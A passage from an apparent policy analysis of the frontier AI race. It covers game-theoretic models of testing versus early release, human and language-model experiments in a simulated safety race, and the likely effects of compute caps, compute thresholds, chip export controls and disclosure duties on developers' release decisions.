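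At λ = 1, both developers release in about 65 percent of cases and both test in about 4 percent. In the remaining 32 percent or so, one tests while the other releases, which happens in neither of the original equilibria. Each developer therefore tests about 20 percent of the time, compared with about 13 percent in the dilemma version with the same λ. An outside observer would need many comparable releases to tell these two rates apart, and no industry provides that many.

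The value λ = 1 is only an illustration. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, point out that λ depends on the payoffs' units. If every payoff in the example were ten times as large, a λ of 0.1 would describe the same behaviour. They therefore treat a fitted λ as a summary of behaviour in one game, not a measure of how rational a player is.

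### Steps of reasoning and imitation

In a quantal response equilibrium, players make errors but are right about how often others err. Level-k models drop the assumption that players are right about others. A level-0 player follows a simple habit, a level-1 player does what is best against level 0, a level-2 player does what is best against level 1, and so on for a fixed number of steps. In experiments that the economist Rosemarie Nagel published in 1995, people tried to guess a fraction of the group's average guess, and many seemed to reason only one or two steps.

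If a level-0 developer chooses at random, a level-1 developer releases, because its expected payoff is 4 from releasing and 3.5 from testing. A level-2 developer expects this and releases too, and so do developers at every higher level. But if the level-0 habit is to test every model before release, developers at every higher level test too. An industry's habits could therefore matter more than how many steps its executives think ahead. This would not hold in the dilemma version, where every developer above level 0 releases whatever the habit is.

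Players can imitate others without reasoning about rivals. Evolutionary models usually follow a population of players who compare their earnings with someone else's and sometimes copy that person's strategy. Under a common rule, the probability that a player earning f(B) copies one earning f(A) is 1/(1 + exp(−β(f(A) − f(B)))). The formula resembles the logit one, but it uses what players have already earned instead of their predictions of what an action will earn.

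Suppose many developers play the running example in random pairs. If half of them test, testers earn 3.5 on average and releasers earn 4. With β = 1, a tester that compares itself with a releaser copies it 62 percent of the time; in the reverse case, a releaser copies a tester 38 percent of the time. Releasing therefore spreads, as it does whenever fewer than two-thirds of developers test.

Occasional mistakes do not make testing prevail in the long run. An industry in which everyone releases switches to testing only if about two-thirds of the developers happen to test at once, but it switches back once about a third release. *Stochastic Coalitional Better-response Dynamics and Strong Nash Equilibrium* (2015) describes the earlier finding by Kandori and colleagues that learning with rare mistakes selects the risk-dominant equilibrium in such games. Its own result is that groups of players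 who can change their actions together end up at the payoff-dominant equilibrium, which in the running example would mean that both developers test.

Attitudes to risk can also affect which equilibrium noisy learning leads to. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) proves that they make no difference if the same equilibrium gives players both the highest payoff and the highest worst-case payoff. The running example does not meet this condition, because testing together gives the highest payoff but releasing has the better worst case, in which a developer still gets 3.

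These methods agree so well partly because the example has only two players. *Evolutionary and asymptotic stability in symmetric multi-player games* reports Kim's finding that the standard criteria all select the risk-dominant action in games with two players and two actions, but can disagree when there are more players. *Coordination problems on networks revisited* (2021) reviews experiments suggesting that people in large groups tend to play more cautiously and that more rounds of play usually help a group reach the better equilibrium. There are few frontier developers, which favours coordination, but they make major releases only a few times a year, so they get little practice.

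### People in an idealised AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a race of this kind. They recruited 471 people through the online platform Prolific, and 340 finished the experiment. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. The main analysis covers 338 people, 44 percent of them from South Africa.

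Each participant played a company racing against one other company. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe development moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe development moved it one and a half. Each player earned 1 point for the round if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one, which makes nine rounds on average. The leader at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

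Unsafe development also carried a risk of a setback, in which the player lost all the points from the race. The risk grew with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the treatment. Only a winner or players who tied faced this risk, so a player who lost the race kept the points from each round.

Suppose first that players can only be safe throughout or unsafe throughout. Two safe players expect 59 points each. If r is the maximum risk, two unsafe players expect 68(1 − r) each. When an unsafe player faces a safe one, the unsafe player expects 121.6(1 − r) and the safe one gets 5.4. Both being safe is an equilibrium if 59 is at least 121.6(1 − r), which means r is at least about 0.515. Both being unsafe is an equilibrium if 68(1 − r) is at least 5.4, which means r is at most about 0.921. Between those values of r, both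 outcomes are equilibria, so the race is a coordination game.

The belief needed in each treatment follows from the same formulas.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | How sure a player must be that the rival is safe | Observed Unsafe choices after round one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | Unsafe is always better | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 68% | 56% |
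| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 3% | 56% |

At a maximum risk of 60 percent, a player needs almost exactly the same confidence in the rival as a developer in the running example. At 90 percent, the player needs hardly any, and being safe is risk dominant by a wide margin. Risk dominance therefore predicts far fewer Unsafe choices at 90 percent than at 60. Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered the weaker prediction that the higher risk would make people act more safely, but they found no difference. They had also planned to test whether people who accept bigger gambles choose Unsafe more often, and found no evidence that they do.

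The boundaries at 0.515 and 0.921 do not hold once players can react to each other. A player who chooses Unsafe once and Safe from then on finishes half a step ahead of one who always chooses Safe, at little risk. When Fernández Domingos and Han add strategies that copy the rival's last move, always choosing Safe is not an equilibrium in any of the three treatments. At 90 percent, the only equilibrium is for both players to start with Safe and then copy each other, so both stay safe. More than half of the actual choices were Unsafe, so that prediction failed too.

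The 10 percent treatment was not in the original plan and was added after the first results. Participants chose Unsafe more often in it than in the other two treatments. (One figure caption in the paper reverses the direction, but the table of averages is clear.) The difference is statistically significant in simple comparisons but not in regressions that control for nationality and other factors. Nationality matters here because 69 percent of participants in the 10 percent treatment were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent treatment.

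The findings about rivals, falling behind and early moves come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers chose after seeing their planned tests fail. The clearest finding is that participants followed their rivals. After a rival chose Unsafe, the odds that a participant chose Unsafe were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the regression. Someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 65 to 70 percent of the time. The effect is smaller and narrowly misses significance in the mixed-effects regression that the researchers had planned for their question about risk attitudes.

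The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, a participant's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for each step they were behind. This result is barely significant if the regression includes the participant's first move and not significant otherwise. For participants who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimate has the opposite sign, so those further ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again. Participants whose first choice was Unsafe also made more Unsafe choices later, by about a third in the simplest regression, but this estimate also becomes uncertain when the regression includes the state of the race.

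These associations don't establish causation, as Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge, because each choice depends on the whole earlier history of the race. A person inclined to hurry may begin with unsafe choices, provoke the rival, and continue making unsafe choices because of that same inclination.

They also fitted an imitation model to the results. With strong imitation of high earners, the model predicts almost universal Unsafe play at 10 and 60 percent and almost none at 90 percent. To match what people did, they had to set β at 0.01, which makes imitation so weak that a player copies someone who earns 30 points more only 57 percent of the time. With choices that noisy, nearly any model predicts close to an even split, so the good fit is little evidence that people learn by imitation.

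### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the two-player race and compared their first five rounds with those of the human participants. People chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. GPT-5-nano chose it 17 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 percent, Claude Opus 5 33 percent, GPT-5.4-nano 54 percent, and the three Gemini models between 73 and 83 percent.

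Players with similar averages can behave differently. Pham and colleagues found eleven common patterns of play that covered about 87 percent of the human and model players' records, and every pattern included human players. GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human average, but about half of its races fitted none of the patterns. Claude Opus 5 reacted to risk far more strongly than people did, choosing Unsafe in nearly every decision at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest.

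The models also probably did not always understand the game. Pham and colleagues examined this most closely in an eighth model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but correctly worked out the next state of the race only 22 percent of the time and expected payoffs only 17 percent of the time. This is a small, older model, and the seven others may do better. Even models that follow the rules are sensitive to instructions. When the prompt described a company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, the share of Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points in the models tested this way. Among the human participants, attitudes to risk measured beforehand had almost no relation to how they played.

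A game about regulation gave equally inconsistent results. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) assigned language models the roles of user, developer and regulator. The user decides whether to trust an AI system, the developer whether to comply with safety rules, and the regulator whether to enforce them. If the user adopts its product, the developer gets a payoff of 4, minus 0.5 if it complies, or minus 1.5 if it breaks the rules and the regulator enforces them. The developer should therefore comply if it thinks the chance of enforcement is above one-third.

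In some games, users could make their trust depend on the regulator's reputation. In single rounds, this led GPT-4o's agents towards more trust and compliance, but led Mistral Large's agents to distrust and non-compliance. Over ten rounds, the developers and regulators played by GPT-4o started out cooperative but became less so, while cooperation among Mistral Large's agents fell and then recovered. Policymakers could therefore draw opposite conclusions depending on which model they used to run the test. The game also has only one developer, so it provides no evidence on how companies respond to rivals.

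Technical faults can also produce such results. Pechon-Elkins and Chun corrected the first release of their study after a limit on answer length caused some models to return nothing and the software silently filled in fixed moves. In the corrected data, rewording a bluffing game raised GPT-4o-mini's bluffing rate from 8 to about 65 percent but left Claude Haiku's unchanged. Each model's average rate predicted its later choices at least as well as every equilibrium or quantal response model they tried.

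These experiments help predict how AI agents might act if companies let them make such decisions, but they are weak evidence about the companies themselves. A model in a game has no investors, cannot go bankrupt and may repeat what its training data contain about AI races. Running the same model a thousand times measures its response to a prompt more precisely, but does not show how different decision-makers would respond.

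### Are companies boundedly rational?

The Prolific participants resemble executives more than language models do, but not closely. They played for a few pounds, decided alone and saw every choice their rival made. A frontier developer stakes billions of dollars, takes advice from lawyers and directors, and can't observe how carefully its rivals test. A setback in the experiment also harmed only the player.

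A company is likely to reason better than one person alone because it can pay people to study its rivals, check one another's figures and prepare for several outcomes. Directors and lawyers can stop a launch that an excited manager would have approved. A company that keeps misjudging its market will also lose money and may lose its independence. Economists therefore often assume that firms maximize profit, even in models where others make errors. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) does this for companies that sell access to language models. In one version of its model, customers make logit errors when choosing a provider, but each provider always chooses the amount of computation per answer that earns it the most.

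That assumption suits decisions that a company can repeat and measure. A provider can adjust how much computation it uses for each answer and see the effect on its sales within days. A company learns much less from a decision to release an untested frontier model, because it makes such decisions rarely, under different conditions each time, and never finds out what would have happened had it waited. If nothing goes wrong, it cannot tell whether it judged the danger well or was lucky, and competition does not reliably eliminate companies that were merely lucky.

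This difficulty remains when directors, lawyers and investors are involved, and they bring their own aims. An investor may want a launch before the next funding round, a lawyer may care mostly about liability, and a safety team may want another month. The resulting compromise need not maximize anything, and rivals will find it hard to predict. Companies may also form biased beliefs about each other, because launches are public but decisions to delay often stay secret. A company that judges by what it sees will underestimate how often others hold back. In the running example, a developer should test if its rival tests 70 percent of the time. If it hears about only some of those cases and concludes that the figure is 60 percent, it releases.

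That kind of error is systematic, and the logit formula describes it badly. In quantal response, mistakes become rarer as they reduce a player's payoff more, and players correctly estimate how often others make them. A shared belief that rivals never wait could persist however high the stakes, because companies that act on it give each other no evidence against it. The formula can also describe companies that make no mistakes. If each company has reasons its rivals cannot see, such as a cash shortage or a promise to a customer, its choices will look partly random to them.

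There seems to be no published measurement of how many steps ahead frontier developers reason or how often they err. Early release in the running example does not depend on these limits, since even a perfectly rational company releases if it is less than two-thirds sure that its rival will test. The limits matter more for how strongly companies react when a rule changes their payoffs. A perfect reasoner may switch from release to testing as soon as the rule moves it across the threshold, while a company that errs will change gradually, and one that mainly copies its rivals may not change until they do. The experiment's participants barely responded when the maximum risk rose from 60 to 90 percent, but companies with legal departments would probably respond more.

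## Compute thresholds and compute caps

A compute cap leaves the release date to developers, but its supporters still expect it to bring later and safer releases. Their argument has four premises:

1. The cap binds, so developers use less computing power than they would without it.
2. With less computing power, their models improve more slowly.
3. Slower improvement weakens the pressure to release early.
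4. Developers use the time they gain to make their models safer.

A cap could keep developers from training some dangerous models at all, even if it had no effect on when they release the models they can still train.

### What a cap would have to limit

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) describes two kinds of compute cap. One limits the total operations a developer may use in a period, such as 10^21 a month. The other limits the combined speed of the chips a developer may own. For example, a limit of 5,000 trillion operations per second allows five of Nvidia's H100 chips or 16 of the older A100s. A developer under this second kind of cap can still train a larger model by running its chips for longer, so the cap delays large models but doesn't prevent them.

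A cap on the size of each training run would leave much of developers' computing unrestricted. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, OpenAI used most of its computing power in 2024 for experiments rather than final training runs or serving customers. Developers find better methods through experiments, so a company could obey such a cap and still make its next model more capable.

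Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, writes that to enforce a strict compute limit, governments would have to ban training above it, move all large clusters of AI chips into data centres that inspectors can monitor, track new chips from the factory, and verify that rival states do the same. Enforcement is easier while most AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. It becomes harder if smugglers move chips to scattered, hidden sites, or if developers learn to divide one dangerous training run among many small clusters.

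Barnett also warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips. A company expecting a cap has a similar reason to start its largest training runs early, so announcing a cap could speed up development until the cap takes effect.

A limit on training does not restrict the use of models that already exist. A developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but it can run the finished model on a few.

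### How efficiency gains loosen a fixed cap

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation. If the computation needed falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years a cap of C operations permits the capability that would have taken C × g^t operations at the start. The table applies this formula to a cap of 10^26 operations.

| Years after the cap begins | What the cap permits, threefold gains | What the cap permits, sixfold gains | Cap that holds capability steady, threefold gains | Cap that holds capability steady, sixfold gains |
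|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^26 | 3.6 × 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^27 | 2.2 × 10^28 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

With threefold annual gains, the cap becomes ten times looser in about 25 months, and with sixfold gains in about 15. To hold capability steady, a regulator would have to lower the cap by about 9 percent every month in the first case and 14 percent in the second. Few legislatures could amend a law that often, so most would have to let an agency set the cap or write a schedule of reductions into the law.

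The true rate is uncertain. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year, and at sixtyfold the cap would become ten times looser in under seven months. One way to estimate the rate is to find later models that match an earlier one with less training compute and fit a line through them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses this method to check its statistical model. The method needs at least three such models, which limits how many levels of capability it can cover.

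A cap might slow these gains, because researchers need computing power to make them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 percent of its extrapolated efficiency gains, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes between 2017 and 2023. The first was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network, to transformers, and the second was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both help more in larger training runs. Much of the measured progress may therefore have come from using known methods at a growing scale, and a cap would stop that growth.

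Barnett's 2025 study seems to support the opposite conclusion. He catalogued 36 innovations behind two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute each took to develop. A cap set at either the training compute of GPT-2, a 2019 model, or eight H100 chips would have ruled out only about half of them. The original transformer experiments took about 4 × 10^19 operations, less than a millionth of 10^26.

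The two findings are compatible, since researchers can discover a method in small experiments even if it saves much compute only in large runs. A fixed cap would then still loosen, but more slowly than the measured rates imply. Barnett's count also leaves out failed experiments, proprietary methods and everything done after a model's initial training. The compute used to develop an innovation grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year among those that needed a meaningful amount, so a given cap would probably block more future innovations than past ones.

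### From less computation to slower progress

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that AI progress depends on growth in computing power. They measure capability by a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months.

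In their model, the horizon Y depends on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by an efficiency factor A. Efficiency improves through experiments, which use compute E:

Y = F(AC), and dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)E^λ.

The exponent β describes how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ how much extra experiments help. After a while, A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If training and experimental compute both grow at the rate g, then the horizon grows at

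γ(1 + λ/β)g,

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1 percent. The growth of the horizon is thus proportional to the growth of compute. If compute grew half as fast, the horizon would double every 14 months instead of seven.

Whitfill and colleagues checked whether γ is constant by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose models share the same training methods. After they accounted for differences between families and tests, a single slope explained 91 percent of the remaining variation. However, the comparison covered only two families, and the largest models fell somewhat below the line.

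They then applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows around 2028. In the model, this slowdown means that AI can first complete, with 50 percent reliability, tasks that take a person a month in 2033 instead of 2029. The slowdown has commercial causes, but a cap that reduced compute growth by the same amount would have the same effect in the model.

The result assumes that computing power, not research labour, limits the search for better methods. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI research so much that progress accelerates without more chips. If such a singularity is possible, a cap would delay capabilities by much less.

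A one-off cut also delays a developer less than a lasting limit on growth. In Gan's racing model, a developer that halves its research share finishes only 4.1 months later, in 22.1 months instead of 18, because installed compute keeps doubling every six months and makes up much of the loss. If compute did not grow, the same cut would delay the finish by about 7.5 months.

### Whether slower progress delays release

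In the running example, developers release early mainly because they fear being left behind by a rival that releases early. A developer that tests while its rival releases gets a payoff of only 1. Suppose a compute cap limits how far the leader can pull ahead, raising this payoff to 2.5 and leaving the others unchanged.

If the rival tests with probability q, then under the cap testing is worth 3.5q + 2.5 and releasing is worth 2q + 3. Testing is better if q is above one-third, whereas without the cap q had to be above two-thirds. A developer with no idea what its rival will do, and who therefore sets q to one-half, expects 4.25 from testing and 4 from releasing, which makes testing risk dominant.

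The change is at least as large when developers make errors. With the logit formula, the chance p that each one tests solves

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(1.5p − 0.5))).

| Precision λ | Chance of testing without the cap | Chance of testing with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40% | 54% |
| 1 | 20% | 60% |
| 2 | 2% | 80% |
| 4 | Almost 0%, 76% or 98% | 98% |

With the cap, both developers test in about 36 percent of cases at λ = 1, up from 4 percent without it. More precise choices now make testing more likely at every level of precision, whereas without the cap they at first made it less likely. The cap still allows early releases and works entirely by reducing how much a developer that waits loses when its rival releases early.

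The effect is weaker in the dilemma version, where a developer that releases while its rival tests gets 7. Releasing is still better there whatever the rival does (7 against 6 if the rival tests, 3 against 2.5 if it releases). The cap changes this only if it also reduces the leader's payoff. If that payoff falls by the same 1.5, from 7 to 5.5, the game becomes a coordination game in which a developer tests if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to test.

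A cap may also weaken the reason to test, because a less capable model is usually less dangerous. If the cap reduces the expected loss from an untested release by 0.5 in the coordination version, releasing untested earns 5.5 or 3.5, and a developer must again be two-thirds sure that its rival will test to test as well. Releases would then be less harmful but no later than without the cap.

A cap also may not make falling behind less damaging to a developer. If every developer has trained up to the limit, their models will be about equally capable, and a small head start in winning customers may matter more. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, find that bringing rivals' capabilities closer together can lead them to cut corners on safety if higher performance makes safety considerably harder to achieve. In Choi and colleagues' model, developers are also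 more likely to race when their AI models carry similar risks.

A developer held at a fixed level of capability may also have little time to profit from it. Epoch AI's review of 2025 found that open models that run on a personal computer match frontier capabilities in less than a year. If that continued under a cap, a company that spent six months testing would lose at least half the period in which it had no free competitor. The payoff of 2.5 is therefore an optimistic assumption. It is more plausible for a cap that stops a leader from building an overwhelming advantage than for one that holds several evenly matched companies where they are.

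### Whether developers would use the time for safety

A developer under less pressure may not spend more on safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Safety lowers the risk that AGI causes a catastrophe but delays its arrival.

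In this model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives depends on the number of firms. Below a critical number, a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI, and more resources per firm lower this risk. Above that number, each firm races even though it expects achieving AGI to leave it worse off, and more resources raise the risk.

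Dziuda, quoted by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), says firms would race for something they expect to be bad because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, so they may as well take part and hope to win. The sign probably changes because a firm that values the prize also wants to survive to enjoy it, and so spends some of any extra resources on safety, while a firm that races only because others do has less to protect.

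A cap would delay AGI in either case, but it would make AGI more dangerous if there are few firms and safer if there are many. Dziuda therefore favours limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, instead of always restricting resources.

The critical number depends on what firms expect from success, so knowing that the United States has five to ten frontier developers is not enough to tell which case applies. Executives commonly give two reasons for continuing. Some say they invest heavily because they believe AGI will be good for their company even after allowing for the danger, which is consistent with being below the critical number. Others say they would prefer everyone to stop but continue because others do, as firms above the critical number would.

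Jensen and colleagues start instead from the price of compute and reach a similar conclusion. In their model, a developer that uses X_p compute on performance and X_s on safety achieves performance p = BX_p^β and safety s = AX_s^α p^(−θ), where s is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster. The exponents α and β describe how well safety and performance respond to compute, θ describes how much harder safety becomes as performance improves, and A and B are constants. In the equilibria they computed for two identical developers, a higher compute price raises safety only if θ is greater than α/β.

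Suppose safety and performance both grow with the square root of compute, so that α/β = 1, and a developer starts with an 80 percent chance of avoiding disaster, or odds of 4 to 1. If it halves the compute it uses for each and θ is 1.5, the odds improve to about 4.8 to 1, or 83 percent. If θ is 0.5, they worsen to about 3.4 to 1, or 77 percent, because doing less safety work raises the risk more than having a weaker model lowers it.

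A cap only on compute for performance improves safety whenever θ is positive. With θ at 0.5, halving only that compute brings the odds back up to about 4.8 to 1. To enforce such a cap, inspectors would have to distinguish safety research from capability research, which is difficult because some work is both.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks which use of computing power should shrink to allow more safety research. In the baseline, a developer gives 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. A regulator then raises the safety share, but customers can lose at most 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received over the 18-month period.

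If the extra safety compute comes only from compute that would have served customers, and the developer spends more of it early, the chance of catastrophe falls to 51 percent and capability advances on its original dates. Among the rules Gan tested that also cut capability research, the best lowers the chance by less than one further percentage point. Under these limits, most of the available safety gain therefore requires no slowdown in capability progress, but it does affect deployment, because the developer has to serve fewer customers or give each one less compute.

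Taking safety compute from capability research becomes the better choice if delay harms customers little. Delay harms them most if the research chips can serve them as soon as the research is finished. In the baseline, Gan finds that capability research should give up compute too if customers would have less than 63.5 percent of all compute at that point, or if research starts with more than about 64 percent. According to Anthropic's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of its compute spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers, so by this measure a company like Anthropic should take safety compute from capability research.

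These results concern what a regulator should require, because the model assumes that the developer complies. Without a requirement, a developer might change nothing. Gan reports that Anthropic used about 6 percent of its research compute for safety in one week of 2026. If a company kept that proportion while a cap halved its research compute, its safety compute would also halve.

Delay might still help, because Gan assumes that half of the baseline progress in safety comes with time and needs no dedicated compute. This assumption is very important because, if safety knowledge did not grow, slower progress would increase risk by keeping dangerous systems in use for longer at each level of capability.

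### How thresholds change what developers build

A compute threshold lacks the main effect of a cap, which is to limit a leader's advantage. It can affect release timing only through the duties attached to it. Suppose these duties lower a developer's payoff by 0.5, whether it releases now or tests first. The differences between the payoffs in the running example stay the same, so a developer must still be two-thirds sure that its rival will test to choose testing itself.

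A compute threshold can change which model a developer builds. If the duties above the threshold cost 0.5 and a larger model is worth only 0.3 more than one just below it, the developer is better off with the smaller model. The incentive to stay below is strongest for a company near the threshold with modest revenue, and weak for one whose next model will exceed it many times over.

A developer can also stay below a compute threshold without giving up capability. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarizes four methods that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing components of existing models, expanding an existing model, and using much more computation at inference, when the finished model answers a request. Fine-tuning is less useful under rules that count later training as well as the original run, as the American state laws do. None of the threshold regimes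 that Ansari surveys attaches a duty to inference.

Ord (2025) estimates in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that, as a rule of thumb, using ten times more compute for inference improves performance as much as using about five times more (10^0.7) for training. By this rule, a model trained with 10^24 operations and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute performs like one trained with 10^(4 × 0.7), or about 630, times more operations. That is equivalent to about 6 × 10^26 training operations, which is above both the European and the American thresholds, though the model's actual training compute is below both.

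The method helps most with long tasks and with problems whose answers are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming. Many techniques stop improving results after a certain point, though Ord expected developers to raise that limit quickly.

Relying on inference for capability also affects who gets access. If each task takes a hundred times as much computation, the same chips can handle only a hundredth as many tasks, so the developer has reason to charge more or admit fewer users. OpenAI, for example, charged ten times its usual price for the version of its model that used the most inference. A threshold that pushed developers towards inference could therefore limit first releases to fewer users, even without a rule on access.

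Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, is another way to avoid a compute threshold. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes a company that trains a "teacher" above the threshold, never puts it on the market, and sells a smaller model distilled from it. In California, the company would still owe confidential reports on internal use, but not the public report that releasing the teacher would require, so the public would know least about the company's most capable model. But distillation also makes models cheaper to run, so a company that sells only the small model may not be trying to avoid the rule.

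Most of the writers Ansari reviews would keep compute thresholds as a first filter and add tests of what a model can do. Hooker is more critical because she thinks the relation between training compute and risk is too unstable to support a fixed threshold.

### What training runs reveal about avoidance

If developers were avoiding thresholds, unusually many models should fall just below 10^25 or 10^26 operations and few just above. No one seems to have published a test for this, and the data would hardly support one.

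Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute by multiplying its active parameters by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data, then by six. For DeepSeek-R1-0528, 37 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens give about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. *How to update if pre-training is dead*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives roughly that figure for both this model and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Both models used about a third of the European threshold, too far below it to suggest that their developers were trying to stay just under it.

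These estimates are possible because both companies publish the necessary numbers. OpenAI stopped publishing them with GPT-4 in 2023, and other developers of closed models now keep them private too. If an outsider estimates that a model was trained with 8 × 10^24 operations and may be wrong by a factor of two, the true figure could be anywhere from 4 × 10^24 to 1.6 × 10^25, on either side of the European threshold. With only a few frontier models a year, errors of this size would hide any clustering. A company that had deliberately stayed just below a threshold would also have reason not to publish its exact figure.

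An observer could easily mistake the ordinary business decision behind GPT-5 for an attempt to avoid regulation. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 was probably the first in its series to use less training compute than its predecessor. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, days after the European duties began to apply.

Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI started from a smaller model and concentrated on post-training, the later stages that teach a model to reason and follow instructions. Josh You, an Epoch AI analyst quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, believes GPT-4.5 alarmed OpenAI because it seemed worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. The blogger tmychow likewise argues in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* that most frontier models stayed small because researchers found cheaper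 improvements elsewhere in training.

The amounts of compute involved also make it unlikely that OpenAI was trying to avoid the European rule with GPT-5. The LessWrong post implies that GPT-4.5 used between 3 × 10^26 and 6 × 10^26 operations, and GPT-5 would have had to use less than a thirtieth of that to fall below the European threshold. California's law did not take effect until the following January. Epoch AI also expected training compute to rise again with GPT-6, which would make little sense if OpenAI were trying to stay below a fixed threshold.

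### Chip export controls as a partial test

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. These controls are the closest thing to a compute cap that any frontier developer has faced, but they limit what companies in one country can buy, not how much compute all developers may use. Chinese companies could still use stockpiles, smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad.

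Chinese developers became very efficient with compute. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips, and designed the training to work around those slower connections. DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi K2 also have a sparse design, in which only a small part of the model processes each piece of text. By the LessWrong estimate, each took 1/200 to 1/100 of GPT-4.5's training compute.

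Barnett's 2025 study suggests that when compute is scarce, researchers have more reason to run small experiments and look for methods that save compute. But American companies with far more chips were also saving compute, as GPT-5 shows, and a cheaper model lets any developer charge less. Of the 17 innovations that Barnett traced in DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek had developed only five, and he suspects that this overstates its share, since companies tend to cite their own work. He also doubts that export controls slow the discovery of better methods in rival states, which probably already have enough hardware for the experiments.

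There is less evidence on release dates. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had postponed its R2 model after trouble training it on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. It also mentioned slow labelling of training data, so the shortage of Nvidia chips may not fully explain the delay. If the shortage did cause the delay, the case supports the claim that less computing power slows development, but it does not show that a developer under a cap would hold back a finished model or use the extra months for safety tests.

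A shortage of chips could also encourage a developer to publish its weights, because others can then run the model on their own hardware. DeepSeek was founded in 2023, after the chip export controls began, so it has no earlier release policy to compare with its current one. Meta published the weights of its Llama models without facing such a shortage, so developers can also have other reasons to publish.

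## Disclosure duties

A disclosure duty changes release decisions only if someone reads the disclosure and acts on it, so its effect depends on what the disclosure contains and who sees it. Unlike a compute cap, it does not remove any of a developer's options or limit how far a leading developer can pull ahead.

### What readers learn

| What the developer discloses | Belief that may change | Likely effect on releases |
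|---|---|---|
| Progress towards a new model | How far ahead or behind rivals think they are | Earlier if rivals are close, later if they are far apart |
| Safety plans | Whether rivals expect the developer to test | Later, if rivals believe the plan |
| Test results | How dangerous readers think this model is | Later if the results are bad, earlier if they are good |
| Incidents | How dangerous readers think similar models are | Later for similar models |

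Disclosing bad test results may put customers off. A regulator can delay the release only if it has the legal power to do so or can persuade the developer. A rival may see a chance to launch first, or may worry that its own model has the same flaw.

In Choi and colleagues' model, a developer sometimes gains by waiting to see how a similar model performs in public. Public incident reports would make waiting more informative and so favour later releases. California's incident reports are confidential, so a rival learns nothing from them by waiting unless the news gets out some other way. Public transparency reports tend to reveal both how strong a model is and how careful its developer was, and these can have opposite effects on when a rival releases its own model.

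### Whether customers punish unsafe releases

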